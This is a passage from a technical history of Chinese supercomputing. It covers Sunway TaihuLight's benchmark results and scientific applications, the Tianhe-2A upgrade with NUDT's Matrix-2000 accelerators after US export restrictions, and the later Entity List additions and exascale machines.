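The HPL run used all 40,960 processors and lasted 3 hours and 47 minutes. It solved a system of more than 12 million linear equations, whose coefficients took up about 1.2 of the machine's 1.31 petabytes of memory. TaihuLight ran at 93.0 petaflops, which was 74 percent of its peak and nearly as fast as the next six machines on the TOP500 list combined.

| June 2016 | TaihuLight | Tianhe-2 | K computer |
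|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (petaflops) | 125.4 | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| HPL (petaflops) | 93.0 | 33.9 | 10.5 |
| HPL, share of peak | 74% | 62% | 93% |
| HPCG (petaflops) | 0.371 | 0.580 | 0.554 |
| HPCG, share of peak | 0.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Power during HPL (megawatts) | 15.4 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| HPL gigaflops per watt | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

TaihuLight drew 15.4 megawatts during the run, or about 375 watts per node, including memory and network. Its efficiency of 6.05 gigaflops per watt was three times that of Tianhe-2 and placed it third on the Green500, a ranking by energy efficiency, behind two much smaller Japanese machines. This countered the common criticism that machines built from domestic chips could compete only by using far more electricity. It was still well short of the 50 gigaflops per watt that The Next Platform gave as the target for exascale machines. At TaihuLight's efficiency, a one-exaflop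 HPL run would draw 165 megawatts.

TaihuLight led the TOP500 for two years, until the American machine Summit overtook it in June 2018. It still ranked 24th in November 2025, according to *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*.

### HPCG and bytes per flop

TaihuLight came third on the June 2016 HPCG list, behind Tianhe-2 and the K computer (Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek, 2016, *HPCG Update*). The K computer, which dated from 2011, had a ninth of TaihuLight's HPL speed but was 1.5 times as fast on HPCG. TaihuLight's HPL result was 250 times its HPCG result, compared with 58 times for Tianhe-2 and 19 times for the K computer.

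Heroux told The Next Platform at the time that too little was known about the machine to say exactly why. Dongarra (2016), in *Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer makes its appearance*, blamed slow memory and a modest interconnect. A rough check using the published figures suggests that memory was the main cause.

The SW26010 has a memory bandwidth of 136.5 gigabytes per second and a peak of 3,062 gigaflops, or 0.045 bytes per flop. HPCG needs at least 4 bytes per operation, so it could use at most 1.1 percent of the chip's peak. The practical limit is lower because programs usually store a 4-byte column number with each 8-byte coefficient, which raises the need to 6 bytes per operation. The measured bandwidth was also only about 90 gigabytes per second for the four core groups, or 0.03 bytes per flop. These two corrections lower the limit to about 0.5 percent of peak, not far above the 0.3 percent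 that TaihuLight achieved.

Better software had raised TaihuLight's HPCG score to 0.481 petaflops, or 0.4 percent of peak, by June 2017. *Performance Optimization of the HPCG Benchmark on the Sunway TaihuLight Supercomputer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the programming effort. TaihuLight still scored about 20 percent below the K computer, which had also improved, to 0.603 petaflops. By November 2017, TaihuLight had slipped to fifth place on the HPCG list.

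Oakforest-PACS, a Japanese machine with Knights Landing chips, is a good comparison because each of its 8,208 nodes has a peak of 3.05 teraflops, almost exactly the same as an SW26010. In Dongarra and colleagues' list for November 2016, it reached 0.385 petaflops on HPCG, slightly more than TaihuLight, with a fifth as many chips. That is about 47 gigaflops per chip, against 9 for TaihuLight and 12 after the software improvements. The Japanese chips were four to five times as fast on HPCG, and their fast memory had a measured bandwidth of more than 400 gigabytes per second, at least four times that of the SW26010. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the Japanese machine also had a faster network.

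Other chips of the period had much more memory bandwidth for their arithmetic:

| Chip | Year | Peak, FP64 (gigaflops) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Bytes per flop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia M2090 | 2011 | 666 | 178 | 0.27 |
| Nvidia K40m | 2013 | 1,430 | 288 | 0.20 |
| Intel Xeon Phi 7120P | 2013 | 1,208 | 181 | 0.15 |
| Intel Knights Landing | 2016 | 3,456 | 490 | 0.14 |
| SW26010 | 2016 | 3,062 | 137 | 0.045 |

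The two Intel bandwidths are measured and the others are theoretical peaks, so the table makes the SW26010 look slightly better than it should against the Intel processors. The K computer must have had at least 0.2 bytes per flop to reach 4.9 percent of peak on HPCG.

The SW26010 was an extreme case of a general trend, in which arithmetic speed had for years grown faster than memory bandwidth. Nvidia's GPUs fell from 0.27 bytes per flop in 2011 to a little over 0.1 in 2016, when Intel's ordinary server processors were also at about 0.1. Knights Landing had a better ratio, but only for the 16 gigabytes of fast memory in the processor package. A program with more data also had to use ordinary DDR4 memory, which ran at about 90 gigabytes per second, or 0.026 bytes per flop, no better than the SW26010's measured 0.03. A TaihuLight node had 32 gigabytes of memory, all at the same speed.

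Dongarra had reservations about the memory, but he concluded in his June report that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine". Three of the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize had run their programs on it.

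## How scientific programs ran on TaihuLight, 2016 to 2020

The three TaihuLight programs among the 2016 Gordon Bell finalists sustained between 8 and 40 petaflops, or 6 to 37 percent of the peak speed of the cores they used. On the HPL and HPCG benchmarks, the machine had reached 74 percent and 0.3 percent of peak. Specialist teams wrote the three finalist programs, and large existing codes gained much less from the machine.

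### The 2016 winner: an atmosphere solver

At the SC16 conference in November 2016, a Chinese team of twelve won the Gordon Bell Prize for a program that calculates the motion of the atmosphere. Such programs divide the air into cells and calculate how it changes in a series of time steps. An explicit method calculates each cell's next state from the current states of its neighbours. Each step takes little computation, but it must be shorter than the time a sound wave needs to cross a cell, about 1.4 seconds for cells 488 metres wide. An implicit method finds the next states of all cells together by solving one large system of equations. Its steps can be far longer, but solving the system at each step requires the nodes to exchange a lot of data.

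The winners chose an implicit method. Slides by the Wuxi centre, on the website of the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR (2021), describe a run on all 10.6 million cores with 488-metre cells, 772 billion unknowns and 240-second time steps. It sustained 7.95 petaflops, 6.3 percent of peak. An explicit program reached 23.7 petaflops but took 89.5 times as long to simulate the same period. The implicit program still simulated only about 26 days of weather per day of computing.

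The team's abstract, *10M-Core Scalable Fully-Implicit Solver for Nonhydrostatic Atmospheric Dynamics*, lists the main changes to the algorithm. The program divides the atmosphere into overlapping blocks, finds an approximate solution for each block separately, and uses coarser grids to carry corrections over long distances. Within a block, the standard method handles the cells in a fixed order because each cell depends on earlier ones, which leaves most of a core group's 64 computing cores idle. The team turned this sequence into a pipeline in which the cores start one after another and pass results on, so they never all have to stop and wait. Yang and Fu (2018), in *Application software beyond exascale*, add that better use of memory nearly doubled the program's speed.

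An early version of the program reached 1.5 petaflops on 8.5 million cores (Fu 2016). On a problem fixed at 12.9 billion unknowns, it ran 9.6 times as fast on 131,072 core groups as on 4,096, a strong-scaling efficiency of 30 percent, and it ran faster on 65,536 groups than on 131,072. The finished program had a strong-scaling efficiency of up to 67 percent. Its final run was five times as fast as the early one with only a quarter more cores, so most of the gain came from software.

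A conference abstract from ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, describes a similar solver for an existing Chinese weather model, GRAPES, which ran on more than 6 million cores with 10-kilometre cells.

The other two finalists used explicit methods and reached higher speeds. A simulation of how the fine structure of materials coarsens over time ran at 39.7 petaflops on 9.1 million cores, and a global model of ocean waves ran at 30.7 petaflops on 8.5 million. The summary table in Fu's paper lists 14.7 petaflops for a simulation of silicon nanowires, but the text describes this as an estimate and reports a sustained speed of 6.6 petaflops.

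### The 2017 winner, step by step

The 2017 Gordon Bell Prize went to another twelve-member Chinese team, for an earthquake simulation with grid points as little as 8 metres apart. The simulation ran at 18.9 petaflops (*18.9-Pflops nonlinear earthquake simulation on Sunway TaihuLight*, 2017). One test case was the 1976 earthquake that destroyed the city of Tangshan. The team adapted AWP-ODC, a program by researchers in San Diego, according to insideHPC's *SDSC Earthquake Codes Used in 2017 Gordon Bell Prize Research* (2017).

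In each time step, the program updates the ground's velocity and stress at every grid point, then corrects the stress wherever the rock has yielded, which is the nonlinear part. Each update needs values from neighbouring points, so the program's speed depends mainly on moving data to and from memory. The UCAR slides show how the team organised the work.

The program first divides the ground horizontally into columns, one for each core group. Each core group cuts its column into blocks, and its 64 computing cores divide each block among themselves. The team used a mathematical model of the chip's memory to help choose the block sizes.

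A computing core cannot fit its whole share of a block in its 64-kilobyte scratchpad, so it keeps only a thin slice there and moves this slice through the block, loading new points from main memory as it finishes with old ones. It also needs some points that belong to neighbouring cores, and it gets these through the register links instead of loading them from main memory a second time.

Bulk copies from main memory reach full speed only when they carry long runs of consecutive data. The original code kept every quantity in a separate array, with three arrays for velocity and six for stress. The team merged the velocity arrays into one and the stress arrays into another, so that a single copy brings in related values. With all their changes, the copies reached up to 27 gigabytes per second per core group, 79 percent of the theoretical maximum.

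The last step was to compress the data in main memory. The program calculates in FP32, and the SW26010 has no FP16 arithmetic, but a core can store numbers in main memory in 16 bits, expand them to 32 bits in the scratchpad for the calculation, and compress the results before writing them back. A trial run on a coarse grid records the range of each variable, which helps the program fit the numbers into 16 bits with little loss. Compression doubled the largest problem the machine could hold and raised the speed from 15.2 to 18.9 petaflops.

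That speed was about 15 percent of peak, on 10.4 million cores. Weak-scaling efficiency was 80 percent, and strong-scaling efficiency from 8,000 to 160,000 core groups was 52 to 68 percent, depending on the grid. A version that ignored the yielding of rock had 97 percent weak-scaling efficiency but reached only 14.2 petaflops, probably because it did less arithmetic on each number it loaded. Yang and Fu write that the program was as efficient as earlier earthquake simulations on Titan, although it had only half the memory bandwidth.

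### Overlapping communication with computation

The 2016 ocean-wave model kept the computing cores busy while data travelled between nodes. Each core group's part of the ocean has an inner region, which needs no data from other groups, and an outer region, which does. The managing core exchanges edge data with neighbouring groups while the computing cores work on the inner region. When the data have arrived, the managing core sets a flag in the scratchpad of one computing core, which checks the flag and lets the others start on the outer region. Meanwhile, the managing core calculates some left-over blocks and loads the wind data for the next step. With the problem size fixed, the model ran 56.6 times as fast on 64 times as many cores, an efficiency of 88 percent.

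This method helps only if treating the outer region separately takes less time than the communication it hides. The HPGMG benchmark team found that this was not always the case on TaihuLight.

### HPGMG, between HPL and HPCG

HPGMG (High Performance Geometric Multigrid) solves a system of equations similar to HPCG's. It improves a guess on a fine grid, moves the remaining error to increasingly coarse grids, where removing long-range errors takes little computation, and then returns to the fine grid. It calculates with a few arrays of coefficients instead of storing the matrix as HPCG does.

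Ma, Ao and colleagues (2020) report a speed of 1.036 trillion unknowns per second, or about 1.2 petaflops, on four fifths of the machine in *Solving a trillion unknowns per second with HPGMG on Sunway TaihuLight*. This was 2.5 times TaihuLight's HPCG speed but only about an eightieth of its HPL speed. The result put TaihuLight first on the November 2017 HPGMG list, although it was fifth on HPCG at the time. The American machines Cori and Mira followed with 0.86 and 0.5 trillion unknowns per second.

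Most of the running time goes into smoothing, the step that improves the guess. A simple version for the computing cores made smoothing about 7 times as fast as on the managing core alone. Ma and colleagues then let groups of four cores load long strips of data and exchange the pieces through the register links, and aligned the data better in memory. These changes raised the speedup to between 16 and 18 times. Copying edge data straight from the message buffers into the scratchpads raised it to between 21 and 24 times, about three times the speed of the simple version.

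In the final version, each core loads the next plane of points while it calculates the current one. Smoothing reached 81 percent of the bandwidth measured in a bare test of mixed reads and writes, which left little room for improvement. The team did not use the chip's vector units for smoothing, because rearranging the data for them would have added too much overhead.

Ma and colleagues also tested the overlap method from the wave model. It would have saved 0.092 seconds of communication time but added 0.306 seconds for the outer regions, because their thin shapes require short, inefficient copies. By their formula, overlap would save time only if the memory bandwidth were more than 3.3 times as high.

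| Program | Cores (millions) | Speed (petaflops) | Share of peak of the cores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL | 10.6 | 93.0 | 74% |
| Coarsening of materials | 9.1 | 39.7 | 37% |
| Ocean waves | 8.5 | 30.7 | 31% |
| Atmosphere, explicit | 10.6 | 23.7 | 19% |
| Earthquake | 10.4 | 18.9 | 15% |
| Atmosphere, implicit | 10.6 | 7.95 | 6% |
| HPGMG | 8.5 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| HPCG (2017) | 10.4 | 0.48 | 0.4% |

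Some programs can avoid the memory problem by turning their work into matrix multiplication, which also makes up most of the computation in training neural networks. In *PEPS++*, He, An and colleagues (2018) did this for a simulation of magnetic materials. They converted its most computationally demanding steps into products of dense matrices and spread independent random samples over more than ten million cores.

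### Moving a climate model to the machine

The Community Atmosphere Model (CAM) is a widely used American climate program with 560,000 lines of code, which scientists wrote over several decades. In *Refactoring and Optimizing the Community Atmosphere Model (CAM) on the Sunway TaihuLight*, Fu, Liao and colleagues judged that rewriting all of it by hand was not feasible. Their team had more than 30 professors and students, according to the UCAR slides.

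The team that ported the Community Atmosphere Model (CAM) to TaihuLight first ran it on the managing cores alone and compared three simulated years with results from an Intel cluster. They then restructured by hand only the part that calculates airflow. For the physics part, which covers processes such as clouds and radiation, they wrote tools that rearranged loops automatically and reduced the memory needed for temporary results. One tool worked out when the program used each temporary array, so that arrays used at different times could share space. In the paper's example, seven arrays fit into the space of four.

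A whole core group has 33 times the peak speed of its managing core but only about five times the memory bandwidth, so speedups depended on how heavily a routine used memory. The best arithmetic-heavy routine ran 22 times as fast as on the managing core alone, while routines that mainly copied data ran two to three times as fast. One cloud routine ran only 1.6 times as fast because its arrays did not fit into the scratchpads even after the tools had shrunk them. The whole model ran about twice as fast.

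On 24,000 core groups, about 15 percent of the machine, CAM simulated 2.81 years per day with 25-kilometre cells. A similar American model had reached about 2 years per day on Yellowstone, a US supercomputer. At TaihuLight's speed, a thousand-year simulation would take almost a year, which the team considered too slow. The gain was also small on American hardware. When an American team moved the most compute-intensive parts of the same model to Titan's GPUs, the whole model became only about twice as fast.

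According to Yang and Fu, programmers made larger gains in a second round of work, when they redesigned the air-flow part with finer control over memory. One SW26010 then matched between 28 and 184 Intel cores. The slides give a top speed of 3.3 petaflops for this part, under 3 percent of the machine's peak. They also show that, depending on the programming, a core group's performance ranged from a tenth of one Intel core's to that of 43 Intel cores.

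### Ordinary users

Gordon Bell Prize entries are best cases, because the prize rewards innovation and teams can choose problems that suit the machine. The teams also had unusual help, as staff from NRCPC, which built TaihuLight, co-wrote both the CAM and PEPS++ papers, and Yang and Fu worked at the Wuxi centre. *Extreme-Scale Realistic Stencil Computations on Sunway TaihuLight with Ten Million Cores* describes two years of work on a single type of calculation, from the 2016 prize program to HPGMG. The Wuxi slides give an incomplete list of 14 programs that ran at full scale in 2016 and 2017.

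The average speed of all jobs on TaihuLight would be better evidence, but the Wuxi centre does not seem to have published it. An unadapted program runs only on the managing cores, which supply 3 percent of the chip's peak speed. To use the computing cores as well, programmers can add OpenACC directives, notes in the code that tell the compiler which loops to move to those cores, or they can control the cores directly with a library called Athread. Athread takes more work but allows better tuning.

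Yang and Fu report "many complaints" from early users about the missing caches and the extra code for filling scratchpads. They say opinions changed once programs ran faster, and that people came to value a design that forced them to plan the movement of data. Both had a stake in the machine's success, but other researchers partly agree. *Implementation and Performance of Barnes-Hut N-body algorithm on Extreme-scale Heterogeneous Many-core Architectures* (2019), which describes a simulation of planetary rings, calls the programming "rather tedious and error-prone" and notes that the innermost loops sometimes had to be written in assembly language, the chip's own basic instructions. Once that was done, the program came close to the theoretical limit relatively easily.

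Ready-made software was another weak point. In 2016 The Next Platform wrote that TaihuLight ran a few applications exceptionally well but lacked a broad base of software. *Extreme-Scale Density Functional Theory High Performance Computing of DGDFT* (2020) describes a program for simulating materials that could use well-tuned libraries for matrix calculations, but the type of Fourier transform it needed was still not optimised for the machine.

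Papers on the successor machine contain similar complaints. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PWDFT-SW*, call Athread effective but cumbersome. *O2ATH* (2023) points to Amdahl's law, because each group of 64 computing cores has only one managing core to run the code that programmers have not moved. If they move routines that take up 80 percent of a program's time and make them 22 times as fast, as in the best case with CAM, the whole program runs only 4.2 times as fast. Large programs often spread their running time over hundreds of routines, so programmers must move many of them to gain much. *O2ATH* presents a toolkit to speed up this work, seven years after TaihuLight's debut.

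## Tianhe-2A, 2017 to 2018: replacing the denied Intel accelerators

Tianhe-2A is the upgraded Tianhe-2, with NUDT's own Matrix-2000 accelerators in place of Intel's. It entered the TOP500 list in June 2018 with 61.4 petaflops on HPL, 1.8 times the speed of Tianhe-2. The upgrade came about two and a half years later than planned and still needed Intel's host processors.

### The upgrade that the ban stopped

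According to The Next Platform, NUDT had wanted Intel's Knights Landing chips to add about 45 petaflops in time for the November 2015 TOP500 list.

Tianhe-2's Xeon processors supplied only 6.8 petaflops of its peak. To reach 110 petaflops, the top of the planned range, with the same hosts, NUDT would have needed 30,000 to 34,000 Knights Landing chips, or about two per node in place of three older Xeon Phis. Scientific Computing World valued the order at up to $1 billion, or about $30,000 per accelerator, which looks high unless the estimate covered much besides the chips.

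### The Matrix-2000

Lu presented the Matrix-2000 in 2015 as a general-purpose digital signal processor with peak FP64 performance of about 2.4 teraflops, a power draw of about 200 watts, and 32 to 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Dongarra saw the finished version at a conference in Guangzhou in September 2017 and described it in a report that HPCwire quotes at length.

The Matrix-2000 has 128 cores running at 1.2 gigahertz. Each core has two 256-bit vector units, and each unit can multiply and add four FP64 numbers per clock cycle, so a core does 16 operations per cycle. The peak is 128 × 16 × 1.2 = 2,458 gigaflops, as Lu had promised. Peak power rose to 240 watts, which gives 10.2 gigaflops per watt, almost the same as TaihuLight's SW26010. The chip is twice as fast in FP32, at 4.9 teraflops, but it has no FP16 arithmetic, according to WikiChip's *Matrix-2000*.

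The finished chip uses eight channels of ordinary DDR4 instead of the planned stacked high-bandwidth memory. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) attributes the change to the cost and difficulty of making stacked memory.

The finished chip also looked little like a signal processor. Like the Xeon Phi, it has simple general-purpose cores with caches, and they run a small version of Linux. The cores form four groups of 32, which NUDT calls supernodes. The hardware keeps the caches consistent within a supernode but not between them, so the chip works much like four small processors in one package.

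Dongarra told HPCwire that NUDT said the chip was made in China but did not want the manufacturing process disclosed. Nobody outside NUDT appears to have confirmed the claim.

### Compared with the old and the denied Xeon Phi

Dongarra judged that the Matrix-2000 had "about the same level of performance" as Knights Landing, while WikiChip calls it "not nearly as powerful". The comparison depends largely on whether one looks at arithmetic or memory performance.

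| | Knights Corner (replaced) | Matrix-2000 | Knights Landing (denied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, FP64 (teraflops) | 1.0 | 2.46 | up to 3.46 |
| Memory per chip (GB) | 8 | 64 | 16 fast, plus DDR4 |
| Measured memory bandwidth (GB/s) | about 180 | 96 | about 490 |
| Bytes per flop | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The bandwidth and bytes per flop for Knights Corner, the generation of Xeon Phi in Tianhe-2, come from a slightly faster model than the one NUDT used. The Matrix-2000 bandwidth comes from insideHPC's *China Upgrading Milky Way 2 Supercomputer to 95 Petaflops* (2017), which reports 96 gigabytes per second in a standard memory test, 62.5 percent of the theoretical maximum of 153.6.

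The Matrix-2000 had at least 70 percent of the denied chip's peak arithmetic speed, a respectable result for a first accelerator of this size, but only a fifth of that chip's memory bandwidth. It had even less memory bandwidth than the Xeon Phi it replaced, although it could do more than twice as much arithmetic per second.

Replacing three Xeon Phis with two Matrix-2000s raised each node's accelerator performance from 3.0 to 4.9 teraflops but cut accelerator memory bandwidth from about 500 to 192 gigabytes per second. Accelerator memory grew from 24 to 128 gigabytes per node, so users with large problems could keep far more data on the accelerators and move less of it to and from the Xeons. A program that already fitted into 24 gigabytes and spent most of its time reading memory could run more slowly than before.

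### What NUDT kept and what else it changed

Each node of Tianhe-2A still has two 12-core Xeons from the Ivy Bridge generation that Intel had delivered before the ban. NUDT used 35,584 of them, 3,584 more than in Tianhe-2, and they supply about 8 percent of peak performance. Lu's 2015 plan had left open whether the host processors would be "Xeon or China CPU".

The Next Platform reports that NUDT's new network raised the bandwidth of each port from 80 to 112 gigabits per second and cut message latency from 1.57 microseconds to 1. Bandwidth rose by 40 percent while a node's announced peak performance rose by more than 50 percent, so bandwidth fell slightly relative to peak performance. Storage grew from 12.4 to 19 petabytes, and the number of racks from 170 to 199.

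NUDT offered two standard ways to program the new chip: OpenMP, in which programmers mark the loops that should run in parallel, and OpenCL, which works on accelerators from many makers. Jianbin Fang (2018), a researcher at NUDT, explains that its compiler laboratory built the OpenCL version on LLVM and POCL, two open-source projects with many foreign contributors. NUDT still had access to this code after the export refusal, so its programmers did not have to write a compiler from scratch, though they did replace the part that assigns work to the cores.

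### Results before and after

TOP500 also used the name Tianhe-2A for the Xeon Phi machine in its lists from 2014 to 2017, so benchmark results under that name before June 2018 are from the old hardware.

| | With Xeon Phi | With Matrix-2000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,000 | 17,792 | 1.11 |
| Accelerators | 48,000 | 35,584 | 0.74 |
| Main memory (petabytes) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Peak (petaflops) | 54.9 | 100.7 | 1.83 |
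| HPL (petaflops) | 33.9 | 61.4 | 1.81 |
| HPL, share of peak | 61.7% | 61.0% | 0.99 |
| HPCG (petaflops) | 0.580 | no result listed | |
| Power during HPL (megawatts) | 17.8 | 18.5 | 1.04 |
| HPL gigaflops per watt | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.75 |

NUDT had announced a peak of 94.97 petaflops, but TOP500 lists 100.7 for the same number of cores. The extra 6 percent must come from a higher clock rate, about 1.28 gigahertz if the accelerators account for all of it. HPL performance was 64.7 percent of the announced peak, close to the 64.0 percent that insideHPC reports for an earlier test on 4,096 nodes.

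The HPL result was lower than outsiders had expected. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, thought the machine unlikely to exceed 70 or 80 petaflops, and the result was below both figures. The upgraded machine entered the June 2018 TOP500 list in fourth place, behind two new American machines and TaihuLight, and had fallen to 31st by June 2025.

Reports from 2017 also overstated the gain in energy efficiency. The Next Platform compared 1.9 gigaflops per watt for the old machine, based on HPL speed, with 5.3 for the new one, based on peak speed. With HPL speed for both, efficiency rose by three quarters. At 240 watts each, the accelerators could have drawn only about 8.5 of the 18.5 megawatts, so more than half of the electricity went to the Xeons, the memory, the network and other parts.

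The only HPCG result is the old one from the Xeon Phi machine, which still ranked second on the November 2017 list (TOP500, 2017). After the upgrade, the machine dropped out of the HPCG top ten. For the first time, no Chinese machine was in the top five, according to the benchmark's website (HPCG, 2018). The upgraded machine was also missing from the top 130 of the 2019 list, which included a small Xeon Phi system that NUDT had built in Lvliang.

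HPCG needs 4 to 6 bytes from memory per operation, so the published memory figures imply that the 35,584 accelerators could together reach at most roughly 0.57 to 0.85 petaflops. The Xeons would add to that, but real runs fall short of such limits. The upgrade probably made Tianhe-2A little or no faster on HPCG, which may be why NUDT did not submit a score.

Tianhe-2A would probably have scored higher on HPCG with Knights Landing. American, Japanese and Korean machines built from that chip reached 1.3 to 1.5 percent of peak on HPCG's 2019 list. At that rate, a 110-petaflop machine would score 1.4 to 1.7 petaflops. This estimate is optimistic, because those machines used Knights Landing as their main processor, while Tianhe-2 would have used it alongside Xeons. Even so, the ban seems to have reduced Tianhe-2A's performance much more on programs limited by memory than on HPL, where a 110-petaflop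 machine with Tianhe-2's share of peak would have reached 68 petaflops instead of 61.

### How long the delay was

The upgraded machine was planned for the TOP500 list of November 2015 but first appeared on the list of June 2018, 31 months later. In September 2017 the upgrade was about a quarter complete, and NUDT expected to finish it by November, according to Dongarra's report. *MOCL* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, May 2018) describes the OpenCL software as already running on the upgraded machine. The working system was therefore 24 to 30 months late.

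The ban may not explain the whole delay. Intel released Knights Landing only in 2016, so the November 2015 target depended on very early deliveries. If Intel's schedule had pushed the upgrade to the June or November 2016 list, the ban would have delayed NUDT by 19 to 24 months.

Dongarra wrote that NUDT had hoped to install the Matrix-2000 by 2016. WikiChip reports that NUDT was already planning the chip before the ban and then sped up the work. The two years therefore show how long an experienced team took to finish an accelerator and its software, not how long it would take to start from nothing.

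### Moving programs to the new accelerator

Users of the Xeon Phi had only just adapted their programs to it. Lu's 2015 slides include results from the old hardware, among them a scramjet simulation with 26.9 billion grid cells that kept 79 percent parallel efficiency on 998,400 cores, and an Ebola drug search that tested 40 million molecules in 20 hours. When NUDT announced the replacement, The Next Platform warned that moving programs to it could be "profoundly painful".

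Both chips have many simple cores with caches, and both can do 16 FP64 operations per core in each cycle, so a program that already divided its work among dozens of Xeon Phi cores had much of the right structure. But programmers had to replace calls to Intel's libraries with NUDT's versions and change code written for the Phi's 512-bit vectors to use 256-bit ones. They also had to divide each node's work among eight devices instead of three accelerators, because OpenCL treats each supernode as a separate device.

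Zhang and colleagues tested 70 small OpenCL benchmarks on one supernode, which ran on average 7.1 times as fast with 32 threads as with one. The best ran 31.7 times as fast, close to the ideal, because it consisted of thousands of independent tasks that each core could finish at its own pace. A few ran slower than with a single thread. One of these started its parallel section more than 1,400 times for only 100 microseconds each, so managing the threads took longer than the calculation.

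Programs written for GPUs needed different changes. On a GPU, programmers copy data into a scratchpad before using it. The Matrix-2000 has no scratchpad, so the same instructions copy data from one part of main memory to another. Removing those instructions made four of the benchmarks 1.3 times as fast on average. The order in which a program reads its data mattered far more. In a matrix multiplication, reading neighbouring numbers one after another was 17.7 times as fast as jumping between distant ones.

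There is little evidence for larger runs. Zhang and colleagues ran CloverLeaf, a small test program for gas flows, on up to 256 nodes and reported good strong and weak scaling. But they also reported that the running time in the strong-scaling test hardly fell beyond eight processes, which is a single node. These runs were much smaller than the full-machine simulations on TaihuLight. For a program that simulates the movement of neutrons, programmers worked at a lower level than OpenCL and used custom libraries to move data between the Xeons and the accelerators.

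### A replacement part against a new design

NUDT could replace the denied chip without Intel's cooperation because the chip sat on a separate board with its own memory and connected to the Xeons through PCI Express, a standard link.

TaihuLight, a wholly new design, was better at dense arithmetic than Tianhe-2A, with 1.5 times its HPL speed and 1.8 times its energy efficiency. Tianhe-2A had only slightly more memory bandwidth relative to its speed, with 0.04 bytes per flop measured on its accelerators, compared with 0.03 on TaihuLight's SW26010 processors.

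Tianhe-2A was easier to use than TaihuLight in some respects. It had 2.6 times as much memory and used caches instead of scratchpads. Programmers could also reuse OpenCL code on other makers' chips, while Athread code works only on Sunway machines.

But the replacement left NUDT dependent on a stock of Xeons from 2013, and it could not count on buying newer ones. NUDT ended this dependence only with its next large machine, built around a chip called the MT-3000.

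## The exascale machines China did not submit for ranking, 2019 to 2025

NUDT had been on the Entity List since 2015, but Sugon and the Sunway organisations could still buy American technology until the United States added them to the list in June 2019 and April 2021. By April 2021, according to press reports, China had two supercomputers that ran HPL at more than one exaflop, a speed no machine elsewhere had reached. Their operators did not submit either machine to the TOP500. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from scientific papers by their users and from leaks to the trade press.

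### The listings of 2019 and 2021

On 21 June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced five additions to the Entity List. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, names them as Sugon, its subsidiary Hygon, two Chengdu chip companies that Hygon partly owned, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The bureau also added four aliases to NUDT's entry. It called Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT "the three entities leading China's development of exascale high performance computing".

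The bureau gave more specific military grounds than in 2015. According to Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Adds Five Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2019), it said that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers and that the Jiangnan institute belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff. CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019) credits the Jiangnan institute with designing TaihuLight's processors, but other accounts credit a design centre in Shanghai.

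In April 2021 the bureau also added that Shanghai centre, the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, the chip company Sunway Microelectronics, and Phytium, which makes the FeiTeng processors. The Commerce Department alleged that the seven were involved in "building supercomputers used by China's military actors" (Shepardson, 2021, *U.S. adds Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist*).

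Both rounds came with a presumption that license applications would be denied, whereas the 2015 listing had promised case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) sets out the stricter policy for the seven. A newspaper of China's science ministry predicted in 2019 that the new listings would have no "decisive impact", because Chinese companies could already make the key components, including processors. This was largely true of the Sunway and Tianhe teams, but not of Sugon.

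### Three projects, and Sugon's American design

Three teams competed in China's exascale programme, and all had completed small prototypes by late 2018. The Sunway prototype was about three times as fast as the BlueLight machine of 2011 and had already run 35 programs, according to TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*. Depei Qian told the SC18 conference that energy efficiency was the hardest problem. TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* discusses an efficiency of 30 gigaflops per watt, five times TaihuLight's, at which a one-exaflop machine would draw about 33 megawatts.

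The Sunway and Tianhe teams used their own processors, while Sugon used Hygon's, which were based on AMD's Zen design under licence. Hygon had set up two joint companies with AMD for this purpose, and the licence covered only the first Zen generation. The Next Platform described the chip as a 32-core, 2-gigahertz processor that looked "an awful lot like AMD's Zen". Hygon's chips were attractive because they used x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors, so most existing programs could run on them without the rewriting that Sunway users had to do.

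This route depended on continued American permission. TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* warned in 2018 that Washington could cut off such licences on security grounds, which would wreck the plans for x86 supercomputers. The June 2019 listing covered Hygon and both joint companies.

Sugon had planned a 2-exaflop machine for the Shenzhen centre in 2022. In 2021 Qian said the machine would use a new version of Hygon's processor and a GPU-like Hygon accelerator. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reports that David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, doubted that Sugon could make this change soon. Shenzhen got its exascale machine only in 2026, with processors from a different source.

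Hygon did later supply a smaller machine, ORISE, which Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unfolding an Atomistic World*. It has 7,086 nodes, each with one 32-core Hygon processor and four Hygon accelerators, which they compare to AMD's MI60 generation of GPUs. Its peak is 200 petaflops, about a seventh of what the Sunway team achieved with its own design.

### OceanLight and the SW26010-Pro

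OceanLight, which scientific papers usually call "the new Sunway", keeps TaihuLight's basic design of one large processor per node and no separate accelerators. Its processor, the SW26010-Pro, has six 65-core groups instead of TaihuLight's four. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a run on 107,520 nodes with a total of 41.9 million cores.

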